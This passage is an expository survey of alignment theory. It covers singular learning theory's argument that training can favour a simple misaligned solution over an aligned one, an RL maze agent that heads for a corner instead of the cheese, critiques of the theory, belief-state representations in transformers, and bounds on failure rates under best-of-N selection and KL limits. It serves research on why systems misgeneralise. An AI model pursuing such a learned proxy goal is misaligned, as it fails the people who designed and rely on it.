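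A regular model with *d* parameters has a λ of *d*/2. The network *abx* has two parameters, *a* and *b*, so its λ would be 1 if it were regular. Its λ is ½ because only the product *ab* matters. In this sense, λ is half the number of parameters that the data constrain, although it can be lower at a singularity.

λ enters the posterior through the size of this region. If a setting's loss exceeds the local minimum by much less than 1/*n*, it gives the *n* examples almost the same probability as the best setting does. If the excess is 10/*n*, that probability is about 22,000 times smaller. So *Z*ₙ(*U*) is roughly the contribution of the best setting *u*, multiplied by the amount of prior within 1/*n* of it, which is proportional to *n* to the power −λ. Taking logarithms gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy, a name borrowed from physics for −log *Z*:

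$$-\log Z_n(U)=n\,\ell_n(u)+\lambda(u)\log n+\text{lower-order terms}.$$

For a regular model, singular learning theory's free energy formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that penalises a model for each parameter. In a singular model, the penalty varies across a network's parameter space, so a network with billions of weights can contain solutions with a much smaller penalty than its size suggests.

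### A simple wrong answer against a complicated right one

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the formula to show how training on perfectly good data might still produce a misaligned system. They suppose that *U* surrounds a simple, misaligned solution *u* and that *V* surrounds a complicated, aligned solution *v*. The aligned solution fits the data slightly better. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the log-odds,

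$$\log\frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)}=n\,\big[\ell_n(v)-\ell_n(u)\big]+\big[\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)\big]\log n,$$

if the lower-order terms cancel. The loss of *v* is lower, so the first bracket is negative, and its effect grows in proportion to *n*. The second bracket is positive, but its effect grows only with the logarithm of *n*. The simple solution can therefore win for a while, and the accurate one wins in the end.

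Suppose *v* has a loss that is 0.001 lower and a λ that is 10 higher. The table gives both effects in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Each nat of advantage multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Training examples | In favour of *V*, from loss | In favour of *U*, from λ | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 69.1 | 68.1 for *U* |
| 10,000 | 10 | 92.1 | 82.1 for *U* |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115.1 | 15.1 for *U* |
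| 130,000 | 130 | 117.8 | 12.2 for *V* |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138.2 | 861.8 for *V* |

The odds in favour of *U* peak at 10,000 examples, at more than 10³⁵ to one. The two solutions become equally probable at about 117,000 examples, where *n*/log *n* equals 10/0.001. Between 100,000 and 130,000 examples, the odds go from almost four million to one for *U* to about 200,000 to one for *V*. SLT researchers call such an abrupt change a Bayesian phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

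The neglected terms don't change this picture much unless they are large. If the prior gave *U* an extra 10 nats, *V* would take over about 11,000 examples later. But Elliott and colleagues point out that a different prior can delay or remove a transition, and they regard the size of the neglected terms as an empirical question.

The example is more worrying if the two solutions rarely disagree. The loss gap is an average over training examples, so a large difference on a rare kind of input hardly affects it. If *U* and *V* differ on one example in 100,000, and *V*'s loss is one nat lower on those examples, the average gap is 0.00001, and *V* does not become the favored solution until there are about 16.6 million training examples.

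If *U* and *V* never disagree on the training data, the gap is zero and *V* never overtakes *U*. The odds for *U* are then *n* to the power of the difference in λ. With a million examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of a million to one, and a difference of ½ gives a thousand to one. More data of the same kind only increases these odds. The coin-collecting agent may have been in this position. If moving right had the lower λ, a Bayesian learner would have become steadily more confident in it.

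### What the odds measure

The figure of 82 nats measures how much more likely a setting drawn at random from the posterior is to lie in *U* than in *V*. It assumes a fixed architecture and prior, and *n* independent examples from one unchanging source. It doesn't show that either region is likely, because a third region could hold nearly all the probability. It also doesn't measure the share of training runs that end in *U*, because gradient descent does not draw settings from the posterior.

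The calculation also contains nothing about alignment. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues labeled the two solutions "aligned" and "misaligned", and swapping the labels would leave every number in the table unchanged. The loss and λ both depend on the training distribution, so two settings can have the same values of both and behave quite differently on other inputs. To use the odds to predict behavior in new situations, someone has to work out separately what the network computes at *u* and at *v*, and how each computation responds when the inputs change. The theory then indicates which of the two a Bayesian learner would more probably have picked, but it can do this only for solutions that someone has already identified.

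### Estimating λ in a trained network

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly only for fairly simple models. For trained networks, researchers estimate it by disturbing the weights. Starting from the trained weights *w*\*, they run a noisy version of gradient descent that wanders around nearby settings, with a pull back towards *w*\* so that it stays close. They record the average loss along the way and compute

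$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss nearby}-\text{loss at } w^*\big),$$

where β sets the strength of the noise and is often 1/log *n*. With a million examples, *n*β is about 72,000, so if the average loss nearby is 0.001 higher than at *w*\*, the estimate is about 72. A network that barely notices the disturbance gets a low estimate, and one that depends on precisely tuned weights gets a high one.

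The estimate depends on choices that the theory does not determine, including β and the strength of the pull. Elliott and colleagues note that the estimate approximates the true λ only near a local minimum of the loss. Much of the experimental work therefore compares estimates made in the same way and relies less on their absolute values.

### Evidence from small networks

The most direct test of the competition between *U* and *V* comes from Carroll and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on in-context linear regression. In this task, a hidden linear rule links the inputs and outputs in each training sequence, and the network has to predict later outputs from earlier pairs. One solution infers the rule from the sequence, so it also works for new rules. Another memorises the rules that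 occur in training. The transformers first approached the general solution, which had the lower estimated λ, and later settled on memorisation, which had the higher one. This order matches the table, except that it occurs over training steps instead of the number of examples.

Here, though, people would probably want the simple solution, since it also works for rules that never occurred in training. Longer training moved the networks away from it. Low λ favours a solution early in training, whether or not the solution is good.

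Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They replaced the loss in Watanabe's formula with regret, measured here against the best policy the network can represent. They proved that the posterior trades off regret against λ in the same way, under a condition that holds, for example, when actions have predictable effects and the network can represent an optimal policy. They then predicted that during ordinary training, regret should stay level for long periods and then drop suddenly, and estimated λ should rise at each drop.

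To test this, they trained networks to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid of 11 by 11 open squares. The cheese was in the top left corner in some episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. They could calculate regret exactly, because there are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese. They ran 14 or 15 random seeds for each of twelve combinations of training conditions. They then estimated λ in 25 networks trained under the conditions that most often produced two clear transitions, in which the cheese was fixed in the corner in 40 per cent of episodes.

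| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Second | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Third | Goes straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Both predictions held. Under some conditions, however, the networks went directly from the first stage to the third.

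During the third stage, the estimate fell gradually while the policy and its regret hardly changed, so someone watching only the reward would have concluded that learning had finished. Elliott and colleagues interpret the fall as gradient descent finding simpler ways to represent the same policy.

They also draw a lesson for alignment from the second stage. If training had stopped there, the mouse would have headed for the corner, although the best policy, and presumably the one the designers wanted, was to find the cheese. The earlier agent in this experiment had a different strategy from the later one, and in the Bayesian account that strategy can be the preferred solution at that stage. This conflicts with the common assumption that an agent early in training is a rougher version of the later one, with flaws that more computing power would remove. Existing theoretical guarantees for aligned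 agents usually assume that training comes close enough to the optimal policy. With a million episodes, a policy whose regret is 0.001 higher can still have the greater posterior probability if its λ is lower by more than about 72.

Elliott and colleagues also list similar earlier results. Chen and colleagues (2023) found transitions with rising λ in small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, and Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found them in small transformers trained on text. These transformers first learn which words tend to follow which, then longer phrases, and only later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated λ for separate parts of a transformer, which let them track its attention heads, the components that move information between words, as they took on different roles.

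These experiments use small networks or artificial tasks, and many come from a connected group of researchers. Timaeus, an organisation that specialises in SLT, employs four of the five people who wrote the mouse-and-cheese paper, and Murfet co-wrote both that paper and *You Are What You Eat*. The predictions about the mouse were also qualitative. Plateaus followed by sudden improvement are common in deep learning, as Elliott and colleagues acknowledge, so the rise in λ is the more distinctive part of the result. Even that rise would fit any theory in which networks learn simple strategies before complicated ones.

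### Gradient descent and the posterior

A Bayesian learner considers all settings of the weights at once. Gradient descent follows a single path from a random starting point and can get stuck in a poor region with no downhill route out. Elliott and colleagues call the relation between the posterior and gradient descent an open problem. To compare the two, they treat the number of episodes that gradient descent has processed as *n*. They have no theorem to justify this and describe it as a way to generate predictions to test.

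A stronger claim is that gradient descent approximately samples from the posterior. If so, the odds would approximate how often each solution appears across random seeds, and experimenters could check them by training many networks. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher and critic of the theory, discussed this in the comments on his post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He thinks the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent matters little. A commenter disagreed, citing networks trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division), which sometimes memorise their examples although a general solution is available. Skalse answered that the memorising solution has some posterior probability and so should appear occasionally, and he asked whether it appeared more often than the theory predicts.

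The predicted odds are extreme enough to make this a demanding test. At a lead of 82 nats, nobody could ever train enough networks to expect even one in *V*. If one run in twenty ended there, the posterior would not describe the results of training, even if it got their order right. Even an exact match in order would not show what share of runs end in an acceptable network.

### Does a low λ mean a simple function?

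Skalse's main objection is that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually classifies new digits well. It could also have fitted the training images in many ways that fail on new ones, since such networks can fit even random labels. So something must make training favour solutions that generalise. In the account Skalse criticises, the posterior concentrates where λ is low, a low λ means a simple function, and simple functions generalise.

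He accepts the theorem about the posterior and attacks the step from low λ to simple functions. His example is a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials:

$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

Skalse argues that the model, given the single data point (1, 1), will tend towards *x*⁴, because more of its parameters can then vary freely. The natural guess would be the constant function 1.

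Murfet replied that he was not sure which solution had the lower λ, and a direct calculation suggests his doubt was justified. If all the data lie at *x* = 1, λ is ½ at every solution, because a small change in θ₁ always changes the prediction proportionally. If the inputs vary, λ is 5/2 for both *x*⁴ and the constant function, because the data constrain five coefficients in each case. In that case the formula favours *x*⁴, but only through a lower-order log log *n* term.

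The one-parameter model (1 + θ³)*x*² illustrates Skalse's point properly. Near θ = 0, where the function is *x*², the excess loss is proportional to θ⁶ and λ is 1/6. Near θ = −1, where the function is zero, λ is ½. The more complicated function therefore has the smaller λ in this model. Murfet accepted the general point, and said that λ measures how hard it is to represent something with the parameters of a particular model. Unlike the length of the shortest program that computes a function, λ does not measure the complexity of the function itself.

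Murfet separated two questions about generalisation. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, and he thinks SLT comes close to answering it. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about. He said existing results were far from answering this, because nobody understands what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also agreed that popular accounts of SLT had led some readers to expect too much from it. He thought it was valuable for explaining transitions during training and how structure emerges inside networks, and Skalse thinks it may well succeed there.

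What remains between them is mostly a disagreement about where to look. Skalse favours studying the map from parameters to functions. In his account, simple functions correspond to exponentially more settings of a network's weights than complicated ones, and gradient descent behaves roughly like choosing at random among the settings that fit the data. If both claims are true, he says, the mathematics of SLT is unnecessary for explaining generalisation. Murfet answers that the theory turns a vague question into a more definite one. In a simplified form, he writes the expected error as

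$$L_0+\frac{\lambda+\nu}{n},$$

where *L*₀ is the lowest loss the model can reach and ν, the singular fluctuation, is a second quantity from the theory. Researchers can then ask why these three numbers are small for neural networks trained on natural data.

The exchange matters for alignment because the argument about *U* and *V* also depends on the disputed step. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues have good reason to suspect that a crude shortcut takes fewer effective parameters than a faithful representation of human values, but this is a conjecture about neural networks that no theorem of SLT supports.

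### How exact must a singularity be?

Skalse also doubts that the limit of infinite data is informative. The theorems assume that the loss is an analytic function, which is a particular kind of smooth function, and they describe what happens as the amount of data, *n*, grows without bound. His counterexample has two parameters, with a loss equal to the smaller of |*x*| and |*y*|. The lines of zero loss cross at the origin, which is the most singular point, but a random walk over the low-loss settings would spend most of its time elsewhere. Many networks use a component called a ReLU, which has a sharp corner, so their loss is not analytic either. Because smooth functions can approximate ReLUs, Skalse does not think this is a serious problem alone, but he does think it is one in combination with the infinite limit.

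Dmitry Vaintrob develops a related objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that the theorem gives the right answer for some large enough *n*, but objects that it requires the singularity to be exact, and exact singularities are fragile. Suppose the excess loss for one parameter would be *w*⁴, with a λ of ¼, but a small imperfection adds 0.001*w*². Very close to zero the added term dominates, so the true λ is ½. The two terms are equal when *w*² is 0.001, at a loss of around one in a million. With ten thousand examples, the posterior is still much wider than that, and the model behaves as though λ were ¼. Its behavior matches the true λ only well beyond a million examples.

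In this example the theorem is correct, but it applies only after an amount of data that the model may never see. Vaintrob argues that the problem is worse for large networks, because they have so many parameters in which small discrepancies can matter. In the worst case, the number of examples needed before the theorem applies grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. He concedes that this argument is not strong on its own, since such worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic.

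Vaintrob adds two cases in which he thinks the predictions of singular learning theory (SLT) fail. The first is modular addition, where mean field theory, a method from physics, makes accurate predictions about Bayesian learning that experiments confirm. The leading term in the free energy there comes from how thousands of weights are distributed, not from a single singularity. The second is the approximation of a large weight matrix by a product of two thinner ones. SLT gives a clear answer if the matrix acts strongly in some directions and not at all in the others. In real networks, the matrix's strength tails off gradually, and according to Vaintrob, SLT's formula then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong.

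*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* gives a worked case that is more favourable to the theory. A network with 256 parameters and one layer of 128 hidden neurons has to learn to output zero for every input. It can do this by setting its 128 outgoing weights to zero, whatever the values of the other 128, and the exact λ is 64. But a few broad patterns of error account for nearly all of the loss, and the rest have effects so small that only an astronomical number of examples would reveal them. For any realistic amount of data, the estimate of λ is therefore well below 64. In a sampling experiment, it grew roughly with the square of log *n* instead of settling at a constant. This is good for generalisation, because the network behaves as if it had fewer parameters than the singularity implies.

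Neither piece rejects the measurements. Vaintrob thinks highly of much of the experimental work from Timaeus, and in earlier work with Nina Panickssery he found that the estimate of λ distinguishes networks that memorise modular addition from those that learn it. He would describe such results in thermodynamic terms, as properties of a network at a particular scale, without attributing them to singularities.

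The change would affect predictions as well as terminology, because the comparison between *U* and *V* treats λ as fixed while *n* grows. If the estimate instead rises with the square of log *n*, it is 2.25 times as large at a million examples as at ten thousand. Someone who used the smaller value to predict how many examples it takes for the accurate solution to overtake the simple one could be badly wrong, even for a perfect Bayesian learner.

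## What does computational mechanics say about a trained predictor?

Computational mechanics deals with uncertainty about the state of the process generating the data, whereas the Bayesian learner of singular learning theory is uncertain about the weights. Even a predictor with a perfect description of the process sees only the symbols the process generates, so it must infer the current state from past symbols to predict the next one. Since 2024, researchers have been looking inside trained networks for the information about the past that this inference requires.

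### Causal states and beliefs

A causal state is the set of all pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) derives causal states from the requirement of optimal prediction. A predictor that has the current causal state cannot improve its predictions with more detail about the past. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the process's ε-machine. According to *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), this machine stores less information than any other model that predicts equally well.

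*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, the zero-one-random process, which emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It is a hidden Markov process, meaning that it moves between states an observer never sees, and the current state alone sets the chances of the next symbol and the next state. The states are Zero (about to emit 0), One (about to emit 1) and Random (about to emit the random bit).

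An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 0. The process was either in Zero, which always emits 0, or in Random, which emits 0 half the time, so Zero was twice as likely. The process has since moved on one step, so it is now in One with probability 2/3 and in Zero with probability 1/3. This distribution over hidden states is the observer's belief state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after seeing a symbol *x* is

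$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}.$$

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability the observer gave to *x* before seeing it.

| Symbols seen | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
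| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After 10 and after 01, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the futures differ. After 01, the next symbol is the random bit and the one after it must be 0. After 10, the next symbol reveals where the process is, and if it is a 0, the one after it must be 1. A predictor that kept only its forecast for the next symbol would confuse the two cases and predict worse one step later. Predicting the next symbol well at every step therefore requires information about the whole future.

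The process needs only three states to generate its symbols, but an observer can hold any of seven beliefs about which state it is in, four of them uncertain. For many processes the observer never becomes certain of the state, and the number of possible beliefs is infinite.

### Finding the beliefs inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues' main experiment used a process of this harder kind, called Mess3. It has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 90 per cent or moves to either of the others with probability 5 per cent each. It then emits the letter of its new state 85 per cent of the time and each other letter 7.5 per cent of the time. After AA, the observer is 97 per cent sure that the process is in state A. If the next letter is B, this falls to 54 per cent, with 42 per cent on state B and 4 per cent on state C. A belief over three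 states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state, and the beliefs that follow from all possible strings form a fractal inside it.

They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol in strings of ten, and it never received any information about the hidden states. Its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, had 64 entries. They then ran every possible input through the network, recorded these activations, and used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix *W* and vector *c* for which

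$$b\approx Wa+c,$$

where *a* is the activation for an input and *b* the belief that Bayes's rule gives for it. When they plotted *Wa* + *c* for the last layer, the fractal appeared, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression from 64 numbers to three can find patterns that aren't there, so Shai and colleagues ran controls. When they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the other 80 per cent, the error was similar. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also missing early in training and emerged gradually as the loss fell.

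In Mess3, beliefs correspond one-to-one with forecasts for the next symbol, so the network might have been representing only its forecasts. Another experiment tested this with a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. This process has 36 beliefs, many of which share a forecast. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs well (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between forecasts poorly (0.31). However, the beliefs could be read only from all the layers together, not from any single layer. The last layer needs only the next-symbol forecast, so distinctions between beliefs that matter only for later symbols can be lost before it.

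Optimal prediction requires the information in these beliefs, but the mathematics does not require a network to represent them linearly. Shai and colleagues observed the linear layout in networks trained by gradient descent, and they mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the two-bit process perfectly without its beliefs appearing in linear form. The requirement to hold the information is also less clear-cut for transformers. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time into a fixed memory, so it has to keep everything relevant there. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols whenever it needs them, and Shai and colleagues call the implication for such networks "much less obvious".

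### How attention approximates Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, each step starting from the result of the last, but a transformer processes all the positions in a text in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how the first attention layer handles this in transformers trained on Mess3. The layer starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, as though that symbol were the only evidence. The corrections shrink with distance, and a symbol *n* steps back gets a weight of about (1 − 3*x*)ⁿ, where *x* is the probability that the process moves to each of the other two states. When *x* is 0.15, symbols one, two and three steps back get weights of about 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17.

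The sum ignores how pieces of evidence combine, so it is not a proper Bayesian belief. It forms a fractal of its own, which a later component of the network bends into the correct shape. The formula also led to a testable prediction. When *x* is above 1/3, 1 − 3*x* is negative, so a symbol's influence should change sign at every step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single attention head should not be enough to produce this pattern. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head represented the geometry incompletely and predicted worse, and that adding a second head fixed both problems.

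This goes further than finding a correlation, because they derived the attention pattern from the process before comparing it with the weights. But the match was closest in a middle range of settings, where each state emits its favourite symbol 20 to 60 per cent of the time. They also did not explain why gradient descent arrives at this solution.

### Beliefs about separate parts

A belief over *m* hidden states has *m* − 1 free numbers. Any realistic source of text has far more hidden states than a network has dimensions, so even a large network cannot hold the full belief, and the theory of optimal prediction doesn't specify what it should leave out. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied one way around this limit. If the world consists of separate parts, a network can keep a small belief about each part instead of one large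 belief about every combination.

In one experiment, five small processes ran in parallel, and their outputs were merged into a single symbol, one of 432. Nothing in the data marked the parts. A joint belief about all five processes would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activations, whereas 135 would have been needed if the network had used the joint belief. A network with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint belief, behaved in much the same way.

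They then made the factored solution wrong by replacing the symbol with a random one at a fixed probability. An observer can't tell which symbols were replaced, so its uncertainty about the five parts becomes correlated, and keeping a separate belief about each part loses information. At every noise level, the networks still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, they later expanded to more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. This finding is about training rather than optimal prediction, because the networks passed through a suboptimal solution. The order resembles that in the singular learning theory experiments, where simpler solutions with a lower λ came first.

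In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to agents that respond to each other. For two agents with three hidden states each and three possible actions, a joint belief can need 26 dimensions, while separate beliefs need at most 10. A linear map recovered the belief about each agent almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. They also tested whether the network uses these representations, which the 2024 experiment had not done. They replaced the part of the activations encoding the belief about one agent with its value from a different history. This closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original prediction and the correct one for the new belief. The method did not work for every process. Merging symbols, so that the network sees a coarser record of what the agents do, can also destroy the separation between beliefs.

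### A condition on optimal predictors

Under the central theorem, every optimal predictor of a given process must distinguish any two pasts that the process can produce and that lead to different futures. The theorem doesn't cover training, so it gives no average over training runs and doesn't indicate whether or how often gradient descent will reach an optimal predictor. It applies only to optimal predictors, so a network that predicts badly is not a counterexample. It also doesn't single out one optimal predictor, because two networks could make identical forecasts on every string the process produces and have different values of λ.

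The experiments add evidence about what training usually does, at least in small networks trained on artificial processes. Much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers around Simplex, a group at the Astera Institute. Extending the work to ordinary language is difficult because nobody has correct labels for the hidden variables of ordinary text. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched language models for belief-like shapes, but without such labels researchers can't confirm that a triangle in the activations represents a belief.

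### The string 000

The zero-one-random process can never produce 000. After 00, the observer is certain that the process is in One, which emits only 1. If a 0 arrives anyway, the update formula divides a row of zeros by zero, so the new belief is undefined. The string 111 is also impossible and leads to the same result. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state by an equation that has to hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, so the equation need not hold for impossible histories.

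A network still produces an output for 000, and the regression still turns its activations into three numbers, but there is no correct belief to compare them with. After 000, one perfect predictor of the process might give 0 a probability of 99 per cent and another might give it 1 per cent. No test on data from the process could distinguish them, because the process never generates 000.

Making 000 very rare instead of impossible does not settle what to predict after it. If something unusual happens one time in a million, the right prediction after 000 depends on what that unusual event is, even though each altered process is almost indistinguishable from the original.

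| One-in-a-million event | Optimal forecast after an opening 000 |
|---|---|
| The process emits 0 where it should emit 1 | 0 and 1 about equally likely |
| The process skips the 1 and goes straight to the random bit | 1 with probability about 2/3 |
| A whole sequence consists of zeros | 0, with certainty |

For each altered process the theory does give a definite answer, and in this sense it can predict behaviour on rare inputs. But it does so only for a predictor that is exactly optimal. The amount by which a network's loss exceeds the minimum is

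$$\sum_h P(h)\,D\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h)\big),$$

where *P*(*h*) is the probability of a history *h*. The divergence *D* is the average extra loss from using the network's forecast *q* after that history in place of the correct forecast *p*. In the first altered process, about one sequence in two million opens with 000. A network that was 99.9 per cent sure of a 1 at that point would lose an extra 2.8 nats there. Averaged over all sequences, this adds about 0.0000014 nats to the loss on the fourth symbol. Training would hardly ever correct such an error, and nobody would notice it in the loss.

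A low loss is good evidence that a network's beliefs are right for common histories, but almost no evidence that they are right for very rare ones. For impossible histories, something other than the process that generated the training data has to determine the output, such as the architecture, the random starting weights or the path that training took. Mess3 can't show this, because every string is possible in it. The cases Piotrowski and colleagues leave for future work include processes that, like natural language, rule out many strings.

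### Tests beyond the training data

Testing beliefs on unfamiliar inputs requires a correct answer to compare them with. The available experiments therefore extend the training process in ways that still allow Bayes's rule to give the correct answer, such as using longer sequences. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained transformers to output beliefs directly for five-state hidden Markov processes on sequences of 20 steps, then tested them on sequences of 30 and 50. The error grew smoothly, with no jump beyond the training length.

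In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained a network on triplets of one "parent" symbol and two "children" in random order. Each child has the parent's value with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three contexts the triplet comes from, and each context has its own symbols. In one context, they never trained the network to predict the parent from both children. They point out that computational mechanics gives no prediction for this case, since the relevant states never occur in training.

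If the probability is 0.8, one child makes the matching parent 80 per cent likely, and two that agree make it 94 per cent likely. The 45 small networks that Mohammadpour and Franke trained generalised in the right direction. In the withheld context, they were about as confident as Bayes's rule requires after one child, but not confident enough after two that agreed. Their error in that context was about ten times their overall error, though still far below that of a random baseline. Mohammadpour and Franke attribute the partial success to the networks learning similar representations for symbols that play the same role in different contexts. The networks could have been optimal on the training data without this similarity, so it comes from the architecture and how it learns.

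Large language models allow a different test, because researchers can prompt them with a process that is probably new to them. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models strings of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which the researchers had designed. A linear map from the models' activations recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the encoded belief with another moved the models' forecasts towards those the new belief implies, but substituting a random belief did not have this effect. In two of the four families of processes, the activations also contained clear information about beliefs beyond the forecast for the next symbol.

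Balcells and colleagues chose the processes partly because the models predicted them well, so the experiment confirms the theory where the theory's condition roughly holds. Even there, the match was looser than the R² suggests. The forecasts of Qwen3.5-9B, the model they describe in most detail, were typically only about as accurate as those of a predictor that sees just the last three to five symbols. For most processes, the model's intermediate layers held better information than its final output used. They also caution that the effect of overwriting a belief might come entirely from the part of the belief that encodes the next forecast.

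Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found larger failures in games, logic puzzles and navigation. The rules in these domains are deterministic, and two histories are equivalent if they allow exactly the same continuations. This is the deterministic counterpart of a causal state. The networks did well on standard tests of whether they had learned the rules, but tests based on this equivalence showed that their world models were much less coherent than those results suggested. The networks could also fail when given a slightly different task.

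## What does optimization do to a guarantee about the average?

Singular learning theory and computational mechanics both assume a fixed source of data, but an optimizer changes the source by making some outcomes more common. A guarantee about the old average may still hold in a weaker form, and how much it weakens depends on how far the optimizer has moved the probabilities.

Let *P* be a distribution under which failures have a small probability ε, and let *Q* be the distribution after optimization. The density ratio *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) is how many times more likely the optimizer has made the outcome *x*. Suppose this ratio is never more than *C*. Adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes in the set *F* of failures gives

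$$Q(F)=\sum_{x\in F}Q(x)\ \le\ \sum_{x\in F}C\,P(x)=C\varepsilon.$$

The derivation holds for every set of failures with probability ε under *P*, including one that an adversary picks after seeing *Q*. So an average-case statement about *P*, together with a limit on the optimizer, gives a worst-case guarantee over sets of failures.

### Choosing the best of many

In best-of-*N* sampling, a language model writes *N* answers to a prompt and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. An answer must be among the *N* drafts to be picked, and the chance of that is at most *N* times its chance of appearing in a single draft. *C*, the largest factor by which selection can raise an answer's probability, is therefore at most *N*. If one draft in a million is harmful and *N* is 1,000, at most one chosen answer in a thousand is harmful. If *N* is a million, the bound is 1, so it gives no guarantee.

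The bound is close to the true value when the scoring program always scores harmful answers above harmless ones. The choice then works like Garrabrant's random draws, and with a million drafts a harmful answer is chosen 63 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the effect depends on where the harmful answers rank. If an answer outscores a fraction *u* of all drafts, best-of-*N* multiplies its probability by *Nu*ᴺ⁻¹. With ten drafts, the very best answers become ten times as likely and answers at the 90th percentile about four times as likely, while a median answer becomes about fifty times rarer. A scoring program that reliably gives harmful answers low scores therefore makes the system safer. The bound doesn't assume that the program does so, and it still holds when the program has unknown flaws.

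Testers also have to establish ε. As before, they need about three million random drafts to check a one-in-a-million failure rate. If none fails, they can claim a rate of at most one in a thousand under best-of-1,000. Testing 3,000 chosen answers directly would support the same claim and also take three million drafts. With the bound, though, one round of testing covers every scoring program, including those nobody has written yet.

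The bound is useless against an optimizer that can reach outcomes *P* almost never produces. If ordinary users type a particular prompt with probability 10⁻²⁰, an attacker who always types it has a density ratio of 10²⁰.

### Limiting the average shift

When engineers train a model by reinforcement learning, they don't usually cap the density ratio. They more often limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

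$$D(Q\|P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the outcomes that *Q* produces. Grouping outcomes together never increases this divergence, so it is at least as large as the divergence between the two failure rates. Writing *p* for *Q*(*F*),

$$D\ \ge\ p\log\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\ \ge\ p\log\frac1\varepsilon-\log 2.$$

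The last step holds because *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) is never below −log 2, and the part it drops is never negative. Rearranging gives

$$Q(F)\ \le\ \frac{D+\log 2}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

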